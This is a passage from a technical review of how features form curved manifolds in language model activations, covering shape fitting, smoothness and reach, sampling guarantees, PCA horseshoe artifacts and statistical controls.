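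The durations behind the logarithmic lines run from one day to four years, and Tiblias and colleagues chose more short ones than long ones, so the labels themselves are roughly logarithmic. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the compression comes from the models or from this choice.

SMDS also addresses a narrower question than Theorem 1, because the linear map W can discard any bends that do not fit the candidate shape. On the rippled circle, W could keep the two coordinates of the plain circle and drop the ripple, and the stress would be zero. If a circle scores best, then a circle can be read linearly from the activations, but the manifold itself may be more complicated. Several shapes often score well, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest this is because models build several representations of the same feature. Another possible explanation is that a single curve that bends through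 many dimensions can look like different shapes in different projections.

The method also works for surfaces. For cities around the world, a sphere scored higher than a flat map or a cylinder in all three models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and the flat map 1.93. The title of the paper's first version called the discovery "automatic", but the journal version describes SMDS as a way to test given candidates. If the right shape is not among those candidates, SMDS can only return the one that fits best.

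### Does the question change the shape?

When Llama 3.2 3B reads a prompt containing three people's birthdays, its activations for the birthdays form a circle. At the end of the prompt, the activations still form a circle if the question is who is oldest, but they fall into clusters if the question is who was born in summer. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the model reshapes the manifold to suit the task.

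The season prompts do not establish this, because the label is the correct person's season, which already appears in the question. The activations could form four clusters just because the prompts end with four different questions, even if the model did nothing with the dates. This would also explain why the clusters score so much higher than the other shapes. The questions about parts of the day and about cold or warm months have the same problem. A better test would be to ask in which season a named person was born, so that the wording does not reveal the answer.

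*Context Is King* (2026) studies concepts that the prompt arranges in a ring, and compares the distances between their activations with the distances on the ring. Across eight models, those with a closer match were also better at identifying which concepts are adjacent, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A fitted probe and persistent homology also supported the ring. Persistent homology links points within a growing radius and looks for loops that survive over a wide range of radii, so it can detect a loop without any assumption about its spacing. The correlation with accuracy is harder to interpret because the models differ in size, and larger models could be better both at forming the ring and at answering the questions.

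## What do smoothness and locality require, and where do they fail?

Persistent homology and nearest-neighbour graphs start by linking points that are close in activation space, so they work only if those points are also close along the manifold. Splines and tangent spaces require the manifold to be smooth. Activations can violate either assumption.

### The two assumptions

Smoothness is a property of φ, the map from a feature's values to vectors. Its weakest form is continuity, which means we can keep the change in the vector as small as we like by making the change in the value small enough. Most geometric methods also need a tangent line at each point of a curve, or a tangent plane at each point of a surface, and a limit on how fast it turns. That limit is a bound on curvature, which for a curve at a given point is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there.

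With bounded curvature, we can replace a short piece of the curve by its tangent and calculate the error. Take a circle of radius R that touches the horizontal axis at the origin. Its points satisfy x² + y² = 2Ry. If a point on it is a distance r from the origin, then x² + y² = r², so its height above the tangent is

y = r²/(2R)

On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.2 from one point to another lands 0.02 away from the tangent at the first point, and a step of 0.4 lands 0.08 away. The average activations for neighbouring weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B are 0.90 radii apart, so the tangent at one day would miss the next by about 0.4 radii. Tangents are useful for character counts or years, which have many closely spaced values, but not for weekdays.

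Locality requires that small neighbourhoods look flat and that nearby activations represent nearby values. Smoothness guarantees only the first, because a smooth curve can double back and pass close to itself. If the values form a compact set and no two share a vector, continuity guarantees that sufficiently close vectors have close values, but it doesn't determine how close the vectors must be. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the activations for 1835 and 1935 are more similar than their distance in time would suggest, because both years end in 35.

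### Reach

The reach of a set is the largest distance from it within which every point has a single nearest point on the set. The reach of a circle or sphere is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach. Two crossing lines have zero reach, as does a curve with a sharp corner, because points arbitrarily close to the crossing or corner can have two nearest points.

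*Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proved that the reach of a smooth closed manifold is determined either by its tightest bend, whose radius equals the reach, or by a bottleneck, where two parts of the manifold face each other at twice that distance.

The rippled circle has a bottleneck. Its radius of curvature is about 0.78 everywhere, but points for values 114 degrees apart, which are 4.45 apart along the loop, come within 1.21 of each other. Its reach is half that distance, about 0.60. Ringing can therefore cause small reach, because the similarity between distant values rises again when the curve returns towards itself.

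Reach also puts a number on locality. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, give a bound for two points whose straight-line distance a is at most half the reach τ. Their distance along the manifold is at most

τ − τ√(1 − 2a/τ)

If the reach is 1, two points 0.2 apart in a straight line are at most 0.23 apart along the manifold. Points closer than half the reach are at most one reach apart along the manifold, so any link shorter than 0.30 on the rippled circle is safe.

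### How many points, and how much noise?

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, asked when a sample is enough to determine a manifold's homology, which describes its separate pieces, loops and higher-dimensional holes. Their method places a ball of radius ε around each sample point and examines the union of the balls. If ε is too small, the balls don't touch and the union splits into pieces that are connected in the manifold. If ε is too large, the balls bridge gaps between parts of the manifold or fill its holes.

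An extension of their theorem in *Computing the homology of basic semialgebraic sets in weak exponential time* (2017) combines the requirements on spacing and noise. Let h be the larger of two distances: the furthest that any point of the manifold lies from the sample, and the furthest that any sample point lies from the manifold. The union of balls has the right shape if

3h < ε < τ/2

A suitable ε exists only if h is less than a sixth of the reach. On a circle of radius 1, this takes at least 19 evenly spaced, noise-free points. Seven points leave parts of the circle 0.45 from the nearest sample point, and twelve leave parts 0.26 away.

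The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Seven evenly spaced points don't meet it, but balls of radius 0.5 around them still form a ring. The theorem also applies to sets that are not curves, including a set of seven separate points. That set has a reach of 0.43, the sample contains all of it, and balls of radius 0.2 correctly give seven pieces. Whether the weekdays form a loop or seven points therefore depends on the scale we choose, and the theorem doesn't determine which scale is right.

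Random sampling requires many more points. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) gives a simplified version of the result by Niyogi and colleagues for m points drawn uniformly from a manifold with intrinsic dimension d and volume V (length, if it is a curve). The shape comes out right with probability at least 1 − δ if ε = τ/4 and

m > β (log β + d + log(1/δ)), where β = 16ᵈV/τᵈ

The table applies this formula with δ = 0.1. The last row is the example that *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* uses.

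| Manifold | Dimension | Reach | Volume | Sufficient number of points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle of radius 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.28 | About 800 |
| Rippled circle | 1 | 0.60 | 14.05 | About 3,400 |
| Sphere of radius 1 | 2 | 1 | 12.57 | About 40,000 |
| Four-dimensional manifold | 4 | 1 | 1,000 | About 1.59 billion |

Berdnikov and Liokumovich had 188 objects in the night sky. They could compare the activations with the objects' known positions, which takes far fewer points than discovering a sphere without knowing the positions.

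Noise must also be small compared with the reach. Genovese and colleagues assume that noise moves each point perpendicular to the manifold by less than the reach, and call this assumption critical. In a language model, the noise includes every other feature in the input. Under superposition, these features lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the noise may be roughly perpendicular to the manifold, but it is probably too large because the combined contribution of many features can be much longer than the reach of one curve.

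Projecting onto the feature's own subspace removes most of the perpendicular noise, so it helps to isolate a feature before measuring its shape, but the remaining noise can still be too large. Even after Gupta and colleagues balanced the contexts, the scatter in the plane of the weekday circle was 0.23 radii, while the condition above requires every point to be within 0.17 radii of the circle. Averaging reduces the scatter but leaves only seven points, one for each weekday.

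In theory, the number of dimensions in a layer need not affect how accurately a manifold can be estimated. Genovese and colleagues proved that the error of the best possible estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of points and d is the manifold's intrinsic dimension. For a curve, eight times as many points therefore reduce the error to about a quarter. However, Genovese and colleagues describe the estimator that achieves this rate as impractical. The error bound for their simpler estimator shrinks as (log n/n)^(1/D), where D is the dimension of the whole space. With D in the thousands, more data would hardly improve that bound.

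*Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) shows that, under several models of noise, researchers can clean a sample that includes points far from the manifold. But such a guarantee still requires knowing or assuming the reach, which is hard to check. Aamari and colleagues proved that no method can reliably estimate reach from any number of points without a further limit on how quickly curvature changes, because the manifold could have a tiny, sharp bend between the sample points.

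### What one false link does

Suppose the average activations for the years 1900 to 1999 lie one unit apart along an open curve, which bends so that 1999 is 5 units from 1900. If we link each year only to the next, the distance from 1900 to 1999 along the links is 99, the correct distance along the curve. Adding one false link between 1900 and 1999 reduces their distance to 5 and closes the links into a loop of length 104. Any two years more than 52 apart now have a shorter route through the false link, which shortens 1,128 of the 4,950 distances between pairs of years.

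A link between 1900 and 1999 could easily arise if we joined each year to its ten nearest neighbours, as Modell and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. The year 1900 has neighbours on only one side, so its tenth neighbour along the curve is 10 units away. The year 1999 is only 5 units away, so it gets a link. Using fewer neighbours would help, but the graph may then split where the points are sparse. Modell and colleagues therefore used the smallest number that kept the graph connected.

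Their near-perfect chronological order is evidence against a serious shortcut. With the shortcut in the example, distances from 1900 would rise until 1952 and then fall, and their rank correlation with the year would drop from 1 to about 0.14. Modell and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can cause "enormous errors" and that researchers often have to remove the false links by hand. If researchers use the expected order to decide which links are false, the corrected graph will tend to confirm that order.

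*Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2024) proposes an automatic method for finding shortcuts, using a form of curvature defined on graphs. The ends of a good link usually have neighbours that are close to one another. The ends of a shortcut have neighbours in distant parts of the manifold, which makes the link's curvature strongly negative. The method removes these suspected shortcuts from the graph, then uses distances in the remaining graph to avoid discarding good links.

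Removing the longest links is simpler but less reliable. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) reports that, in experiments with noisy samples, length alone failed to separate shortcuts from good links. The Ollivier–Ricci measure alone also misclassified links often, while the paper's own measure consistently found the shortcuts without removing too many good links. None of these methods needs the feature's values, so a researcher could apply them before checking whether the years are in order.

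### Smoothness from the network

The layers of standard networks are continuous functions, so if an image changes gradually, as when a lamp brightens, the activations cannot jump. But they can change very quickly, and their path can have corners.

Corners are common in networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes how these units divide activation space. Each neuron computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and the points where this equals zero form a hyperplane that separates the region where the neuron is on from the region where it is off. Two neurons can divide a plane into four regions, and many neurons divide a space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes.

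Within a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the network acts as a single affine map, x → Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector. Neurons in later layers divide the polytopes further, and their boundaries can bend where they meet those from earlier layers. Black and colleagues label each polytope with a list containing a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, though more slowly than a count of all on-off combinations would suggest.

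A straight path through the input space of such a network becomes a chain of straight segments, with a possible corner wherever it crosses a boundary. The reach at a corner is zero, so the theorems on sampling strictly do not apply. In practice, small corners may not matter, because smoothness is best understood as a claim about a particular scale. For example, a regular 16-sided polygon with its corners on a circle of radius 1 stays within 0.02 of the circle. If the noise is larger than that, we can't tell the polygon from the circle, and a smooth curve is a reasonable description.

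Black and colleagues expect later layers to transform activations similarly in neighbouring polytopes. In image classifiers and language models, they found that the density of polytope boundaries reflected boundaries between meanings. Feature manifolds are compatible with this account because they describe where activations lie, not how later layers transform them. A manifold that crosses many polytope boundaries may be smooth in its own layer but sharply bent in the next.

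The polytope view also implies that scaling an activation can change more than a feature's strength. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's activations for a cougar without changing their direction, the network classified the cougar as a cheetah. Scaling had moved the activations into regions where different neurons were on. The rays of a cone can therefore keep the same meaning over some range of strengths but not beyond it.

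Many language models use smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU, and Black and colleagues suggest treating these models' regions as polytopes with soft boundaries. A smooth function has no corners, but it can still bend very sharply. Attention multiplies quantities computed from activations, so transformers are not affine within regions even if their neurons use ReLU.

### Text has gaps

A network's continuity constrains its activations less when the input is text, because text does not vary continuously. A language model looks up one vector for each token, and no token lies halfway between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", so continuity does not require the vectors for these two words to be close. Training has to bring them together, for example because the two words appear in similar contexts.

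Any assignment of seven different vectors to the seven weekdays is continuous, since each day is a positive distance from the others. Infinitely many smooth curves pass through these vectors, because we can order the days in 360 different closed loops, ignoring direction and starting point, and draw the curve between any two neighbours however we like. Gupta and colleagues showed that the shortest loop follows the calendar, which is evidence about the order of the days but not about what lies between them.

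The claim that a curve is smooth is meaningful only if the feature has intermediate values, and years and character counts have many. Suppose we omit one year from the data, and the points for the years on either side of it are a distance r apart. If the curve between them has a radius of curvature of at least R, the omitted year should lie within about r²/(8R) of the straight line that joins its neighbours. With r = 0.4 and R = 1, that is 0.02. A larger error would show that the curve bends more sharply than we assumed, or that the averages are noisy. *The Shape of Beliefs* used the same idea when it replaced one classifier with a blend of its neighbours.

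Smoothness is easier to test with images and robot joints than with weekdays, because their values can change by small amounts. A phrase such as "the night between Tuesday and Wednesday" might supply an intermediate value for weekdays. Steering can also create activations between two weekdays, but ordinary inputs may never produce them.

A curve may not be smooth even if it has many closely spaced values. If the similarity between years followed an exact exponential, as in the idealised account by Karkada and colleagues, the curve would be continuous but have no tangent anywhere. PCA and the Manifold Probe would still produce a smooth curve, because both favour the smooth part. Their curves are therefore weak evidence about finer detail.

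### Testing token embeddings

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, developed a statistical test of the manifold model and applied it to the input embeddings of four open language models. These embeddings are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer processes them, so they don't depend on context.

The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a d-dimensional manifold with evenly spread points, the count grows as rᵈ while r is small compared with the reach, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope is therefore evidence against a manifold with the assumed reach.

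A change in slope could also come from noise. For example, a long, narrow strip of points looks two-dimensional at distances smaller than its width, so the slope is 2. At larger distances it looks like a line, and the slope falls to 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore also tested a broader model they call a fiber bundle, in which every point of a manifold has a similar small-scale set attached to it. In this model, the slope can fall with distance but never rise.

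Under the additive model, a feature's raw activation set has this form if the other features are independent of the feature's value, because the activations are then spread the same way around every point on the manifold.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject the manifold model | Tokens that reject the fiber bundle model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
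| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

The rejections amount to about 0.1% of each vocabulary. The other 99.9% don't necessarily lie on a manifold, because a failure to reject is uninformative. The threshold was a p-value of 0.001, and testing 50,000 tokens separately at that threshold would give about 50 false rejections. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Without such a correction the counts would mean little, although the smallest p-value for the manifold model in each language model would remain significant even after being multiplied by the number of tokens.

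A rejection can mean that the set has a singularity, such as a corner or crossing, or that it is a manifold with a smaller reach than assumed. Robinson and colleagues chose the range of distances by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that reach is hard to estimate and that the test does not identify the type of singularity. Some rejected tokens, such as "monitor" and "affect", have several meanings or grammatical roles, so separate regions of meaning may meet at those tokens.

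Robinson and colleagues conclude more broadly from differences in local dimension that none of the four embeddings is a manifold, since a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In GPT2, the middle half of the small-distance estimates runs from 20 to 531, with a median of 389. An estimate of 389 implies that the number of neighbours doubles when the radius grows by less than 0.2%. With only 50,257 tokens, such estimates are unlikely to give the true dimension of a surface, but they do show that distances between tokens follow different patterns in different parts of the vocabulary.

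The paper also argues that singularities in the embeddings can persist into a model's output, and predicts that prompts with irregular tokens will give less stable answers. The theorem behind this concerns generic transformers and sequences of tokens. The experiments measured only embeddings, not the stability of answers.

The test's main limitation for feature manifolds is that it covers the entire vocabulary, including names, verbs, punctuation and fragments of words. Few researchers who study the curve formed by calendar years would expect all of these tokens to lie on one smooth surface with it. In Pythia, the rejected tokens include "1990" and "198". Their rejection shows an irregularity among all the tokens near them, but not among the years alone. Robinson and colleagues note that their method works on any set of points. Applying it to the activations for one feature, at a layer where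 the feature has a clear shape, would be a more direct test.

### Pieces of different dimension

If a single manifold doesn't fit, the natural alternatives are a union of manifolds or a stratified space. The manifolds in a union may have different dimensions and may cross. A stratified space consists of manifolds of different dimensions that fit together in an orderly way. For example, a sheet with a wire attached to it consists of a surface, a curve and the point where they meet. The surface and the curve are each smooth, but the whole is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of that point looks like a line or a plane.

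Under the additive model, the set of all activations is a union of pieces whose dimensions depend on how many features are active, because different inputs contain different features. If only the year is present, the activation lies on a curve. If a hue is also present, and the curves for year and hue occupy independent subspaces, the activation lies on a two-dimensional surface. Local dimension can therefore vary across a layer even if each feature has a smooth manifold of its own.

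Varying strength can create singularities even within one feature. If seven weekdays have separate directions and each can vary in strength, their activations form seven rays that meet at zero. This set is not a manifold around zero, although it looks like a line near every other point. If the values form a circle instead, varying the strength gives a cone, which has no tangent plane at its tip unless it is flat. The manifold description is therefore least reliable for activations in which the feature is barely present.

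The sampling guarantees fail for sets with zero reach. Pieces that meet form such a set unless their union is a flat disc or a similar shape. Away from the meeting points, the same methods can work well if the pieces stay far enough apart. A researcher can also analyse each piece separately, but first has to assign the activations to pieces, which is hardest where the pieces meet.

Bhalla and colleagues respond to the doubts about smoothness by treating the strict mathematical definition of a manifold as a "working assumption". They say it remains open whether real representations satisfy it and whether "manifold" is the right name. This is reasonable for a theory about an idealised model, but less satisfactory for a measurement that depends on smoothness. We can describe seven weekday averages as a ring, or calculate the capacity of an object manifold, without assuming that anything lies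 between the points. But to measure a tangent at Tuesday, or the length along the curve from Tuesday to Wednesday, we need to know the curve between the points, and the seven averages alone don't determine it.

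## Can the analysis produce the shape by itself?

Plots of a feature's average activations along the leading principal components often show an arch, a loop or a wave. PCA produces these shapes from almost any sequence whose neighbouring points are similar, even if the sequence has no other structure. Averaging, templates and the choice of components can also create a curve or make it look cleaner than it is.

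### How similar neighbours become waves

Suppose a network represents neighbouring years with similar vectors, but their vectors have no other structure. For the years 1900 to 1999, each vector after the first is the previous year's vector plus a step of length one, perpendicular to all the earlier steps. The squared distance between two years' vectors is then the number of years between them, and the 100 points span 99 dimensions.

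Number the years j = 1, 2, …, 100, and let uⱼ be the coordinate of year j on a principal component. For these points, the coordinates must satisfy

uⱼ₋₁ + uⱼ₊₁ = c uⱼ

for every year except the first and last, where c is a constant less than 2. A cosine wave of any frequency θ does this, because cos(a − θ) + cos(a + θ) = 2 cos θ cos a, which makes c equal to 2 cos θ. The variance along the component is proportional to 1/(2 − c), so slow waves come first. The conditions at the two ends allow only whole numbers of half-waves. With t = π(j − ½)/100, which runs from about 0 to about π over the century, the components are cos t, cos 2t, cos 3t and so on.

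Since cos 2t = 2 cos²t − 1, the second component is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%.

The turn in this plot is around 1950 only because 1950 is in the middle of the chosen range, so it isn't evidence that the network bends its timeline there. If we used only the years 1900 to 1949, the turn would move to about 1925. A researcher can easily test for this by changing the range and checking whether the turn moves with it.

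A cycle has no ends, so each frequency appears as two components, a cosine and a sine, with equal variance. If the similarity between values declines steadily with their distance around the cycle, plotting the values on the first two components gives a circle.

### Horseshoes, random walks and phantom oscillations

Statisticians call the arch the horseshoe effect. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied it using the votes that 401 members of the United States House of Representatives cast on 669 questions in 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then applied classical multidimensional scaling, which turns distances into coordinates. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

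They then proved that a simple model produces this shape. In the model, members are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1, and the dissimilarity between two members is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. This formula makes the analysis less sensitive to differences between distant members. The first two components are close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is the position on the line. An exact half-wave would have 3.14 in place of 3.67. The larger number makes the first component peak before the end of the line, so the ends of the arch curl inwards. The curve is therefore not an exact parabola, and the members at the ends of the line do not have the most extreme values on the first component.

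*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves a similar result for random walks, in which every step goes in a random direction. When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, as in the example of the years. The k-th component of a long walk is a cosine that accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two waves of different frequencies. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

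This result gives a benchmark for feature manifolds, since a layer usually has far more dimensions than a feature has values. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations for 150 character counts have 95% of their variance in six components. The first six components of a random walk hold about 91%, so the 95% figure is not strong evidence of a compact curve by itself. The count curve is smoother than a random walk, which needs 12 components to reach 95%, but the similarity between neighbouring counts is enough to explain most of the concentration.

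In neuroscience, Shinn described "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper. As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain, PCA can produce oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts do this. Suppose every neuron has the same response z(t), but neuron i reaches it earlier by a small time τᵢ and has its own strength aᵢ. Its response is then

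aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The second term adds a component shaped like the slope of z, so if z is a bump, this component rises and then falls below zero. The units of a network have no recording delays, but they would produce the same effect if they responded most strongly to slightly different values of a feature. In that case the shifts are part of how the network represents the value.

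In phantom oscillations, each principal component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) used this pattern to check a network trained on nuclear physics. The first two principal components of the network's representations of proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. Alternation between neighbours is the fastest wave a sequence can contain, so it would have appeared in the last component if the waves came from smoothness alone.

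### The same waves in language models

Karkada and colleagues derived the waves in months and years from the way words occur together in text. Their theory also predicts Lissajous curves, which they found in word embeddings for historical years. For the 48 contiguous American states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states. The resulting components vary slowly across the map, much like those they found in word embeddings and a language model.

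*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this theory to other kinds of symmetry. Cyclic concepts such as months give circles and saddle shapes. If a month's first three coordinates are x = cos z, y = sin z and cos 2z, the third equals x² − y², which is the height of a saddle. The paper also reproduces the spherical arrangement of night-sky objects, using the waves that fit on a sphere.

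Much of this mathematics also appears in the work on horseshoes, where it serves as a warning. The two uses are compatible, because the arch reflects real similarity between neighbouring values. Diaconis and colleagues compared the order of legislators along their horseshoes with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a group that scores legislators on 20 votes a year. The order mostly matched the ratings. The main exception was that the scaling split relatively liberal Republicans into two groups, because they had broken with their party on different votes.

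An arch is therefore not enough to infer a special mechanism, such as a network that treats the middle of the range differently or has learned particular frequencies for a computation. Ringing from packing would also be a special mechanism, and waves in a PCA plot are not enough to establish it. But the analysis doesn't produce an orderly curve from all data. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* applied PCA to averages for numbers grouped by order of magnitude. In all three models tested, it took four or five components to explain 90% of the variance in the averages, which showed no clear order.

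### Curves from averages and templates

Averaging can produce an arch even if the activations form only a few clumps. Suppose a model has three tight clumps, A, B and C, for "early", "middle" and "late" in the century, and each mention of a year falls into one of them. Let s rise from 0 for 1900 to 1 for 1999, and suppose a mention falls into A, B or C with probability (1 − s)², 2s(1 − s) or s². The average for each year is then

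(1 − s)²A + 2s(1 − s)B + s²C

The averages form a smooth parabolic arc from A to C that bends towards B, but very little of the arc is near any individual activation. Plotting the activations along with the averages would show the clumps.

A single outlying value can also make a set of averages look one-dimensional. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports that the first component accounts for over 90% of the variance between bracket depths in the middle and later layers. But in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical directions and only depth 0 stands apart. The paper describes this as a one-dimensional manifold with one outlier. The pattern could equally be a distinction between "inside brackets" and "outside brackets" that carries little information about depth.

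The wording of a template can make activations similar. Modell and colleagues obtained their loop of dates from the strings "1st January", "2nd January" and so on. Two dates in the same month share a word, which probably brings their activations closer together regardless of what the model has learned about the calendar. But shared words cannot explain why the end of January is next to the start of February, so something else must also contribute to the loop.

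*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows that a dataset's wording can affect whether PCA separates short-term from long-term choices. In a dataset with explicit wording, PCA clearly separated them at layer 0, because the two used different vocabulary. PCA did not separate them in a dataset with implicit wording, although a linear probe distinguished them with 99.2% accuracy.

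### Few values and many possible views

A loop through four values is weak evidence of order, because only three different loops are possible and one of them has to be the shortest. Five values allow 12 loops. The shortest loop through the seven weekdays follows the calendar, which is good evidence of order because it would happen by chance only about once in 360 times.

Methods that search for a particular shape are less reliable when a feature has few values. If a model gives each weekday its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, the geometry puts the days in no order. Yet some linear projection places them at the corners of a regular heptagon in calendar order, and other projections do the same for any other order. A probe trained to find a circle will therefore find one, and it will still work on new sentences about the same seven days.

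Choosing among components creates a similar problem. Ten components give 45 possible two-dimensional plots, and the cleanest may look that way largely by chance. Researchers also choose which points to show. Modell and colleagues removed greyish and very bright colours, names that did not clearly refer to a colour, and some other outliers before plotting their loop of hues. Karkada and colleagues left May out of one plot of months, presumably because the word has other meanings. These choices are defensible, but the resulting plots show the loop at its clearest.

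Two-dimensional plots can hide bends too. Earlier work had plotted weekdays and months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, an open language model, as circles on the first two components. Modell and colleagues added the third component and found that both loops weave up and down through it, so the flat circles were partly an effect of the viewing angle. But the bend may not be special either, since a cycle in which neighbouring points are similar would also produce a saddle.

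A plot can also combine components from different circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Some earlier plots of such networks had shown puzzling shapes instead of circles because the two plotted components carried waves of different frequencies, which together traced a Lissajous curve. Pairing components with the same frequency would avoid this.

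### Which controls separate the cases?

Each of the following controls addresses a different error.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the feature's values to the activations at random | A shape unrelated to the values |
| Reordered values | Relabels whole groups, so that every Tuesday counts as a Friday, for example | A method that finds the shape in any order |
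| Held-out template | Repeats the analysis with new wording | A shape that depends on one template |
| Untrained network | Runs the same inputs through random weights | A shape that comes from the inputs or the architecture |
| Surrogate data | Repeats the analysis on random vectors whose similarity declines in the same way | A shape that requires only similar neighbours |

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control to apply. Tiblias and colleagues used it to test their candidate shapes. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, probes scored about 50% at every layer with shuffled labels and roughly 80% to 99% with the real ones. But this control doesn't rule out a horseshoe, whose neighbouring values really are similar, or a difference in vocabulary that goes with the labels.

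Shuffling also tests whether a distinction is readable, not how groups are arranged. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested arrangement with a better null, randomly permuting the dimensions of the activation space separately for each of eight experimental conditions. This preserves all the distances within a condition but scrambles the directions between conditions. The method would suit feature manifolds with many examples of each value.

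A few studies test on held-out wording, though they often test probes rather than a plotted curve. *The Shape of Wisdom* tested its averages this way. The bracket probes lost much of their accuracy on new tokens, which shows why the check matters.

Studies of vision networks commonly use untrained networks as controls, including those on manifold capacity, intrinsic dimension and curvature. For language models, *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses an untrained network as one of four controls when analyzing the path an activation takes from layer to layer. The horseshoe problem is especially relevant to such paths because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, much as a random walk adds steps.

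Two of the other controls in that paper would not detect a horseshoe artifact. One randomly reorders the layers before measuring the path. PCA ignores the order of points, so the points would stay on the same arch, and reordering would disrupt the smooth path of a random walk just as it would disrupt a meaningful path. The other control compares PCA with two other projection methods, but agreement between methods is only weak evidence against an artifact, since Diaconis and colleagues obtained similar pictures from multidimensional scaling and PCA.

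Random directions provide another baseline. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) claims that vectors for steering Gemma 2B lie on a cylinder. Along the cylinder's axis, the loss varied by 6.05 with the chosen directions and by 1.59 with random ones. Around the cylinder, it varied by only 0.51 and 0.07, respectively. The chosen directions affect the loss more than random ones do, but most of the variation is along the axis, so the evidence for the round part of the shape is weaker.

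Surrogate data are the most informative control for a horseshoe. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) used this kind of control to test the local dimension of word embeddings. It compared samples of 2,000 words from two sets of embeddings with random Gaussian points that had the same covariance. The estimated local dimension was 26 to 27 for the real embeddings and 61 to 71 for the random points, so covariance alone did not explain the low dimension.

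Quigley then retrained embeddings on a slice of Wikipedia with the words in random order, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. At most 13% of the shortfall in dimension remained. A measure of neighbourhood overlap did less well, because although it exceeded the surrogates in every model trained on normal text, one training method reproduced 91% of the excess from shuffled text. A third measure, which some researchers use to detect tree-like structure, stayed within two standard deviations of the surrogate average. Quigley used only one slice of Wikipedia and three shuffles, but the results show that the choice of statistic matters.

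Testing the curve of a single feature requires surrogate data with an order. A random cloud with matched covariance has none, so it would appear as a blob rather than an arch. For years, a suitable surrogate would be random vectors whose similarity declines with the interval between years as it does in the model. The surrogate should not copy every similarity exactly, because the full table of similarities determines the curve up to rotation, so the surrogate would always reproduce the model's curve. A test for ringing should match only the similarities between nearby years and let the rest decline smoothly.

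Karkada and colleagues did nearly this when they calculated the curve that an exponential decline implies and compared it with the real embeddings. The smooth decline accounts for most of the shape of the month and year embeddings, but not for details such as the kinks at the two world wars.

Economists face a related problem with series that drift over time. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) warn that a few factors can appear to explain most of the drift, and recommend comparing the analysis of the values with an analysis of their changes. For a feature manifold, this means applying PCA to the steps between neighbouring averages. In the perpendicular-years example, the steps are all equally long and perpendicular, so the arch disappears. On a true circle, the steps also form a circle. The test is less decisive for a curve that is smooth over many values, because its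 steps also change smoothly. The steps are also more sensitive to sampling noise than the averages are. None of these controls can show that a model uses the shape, because that requires intervening on the activations.

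## Is a curved cluster one feature or several?

Even a loop that passes all of these controls could be one feature, two or many. The weekday circle might be a single two-dimensional feature whose value is an angle. It might also be two one-dimensional features, one per coordinate, that trace the circle together, or seven narrow features, one per day, whose directions point to different parts of the circle. The same points fit all three descriptions, so choosing between them takes other evidence, such as how the coordinates depend on each other, whether the circle has intermediate values, or how later layers use it.

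### When is a feature irreducible?

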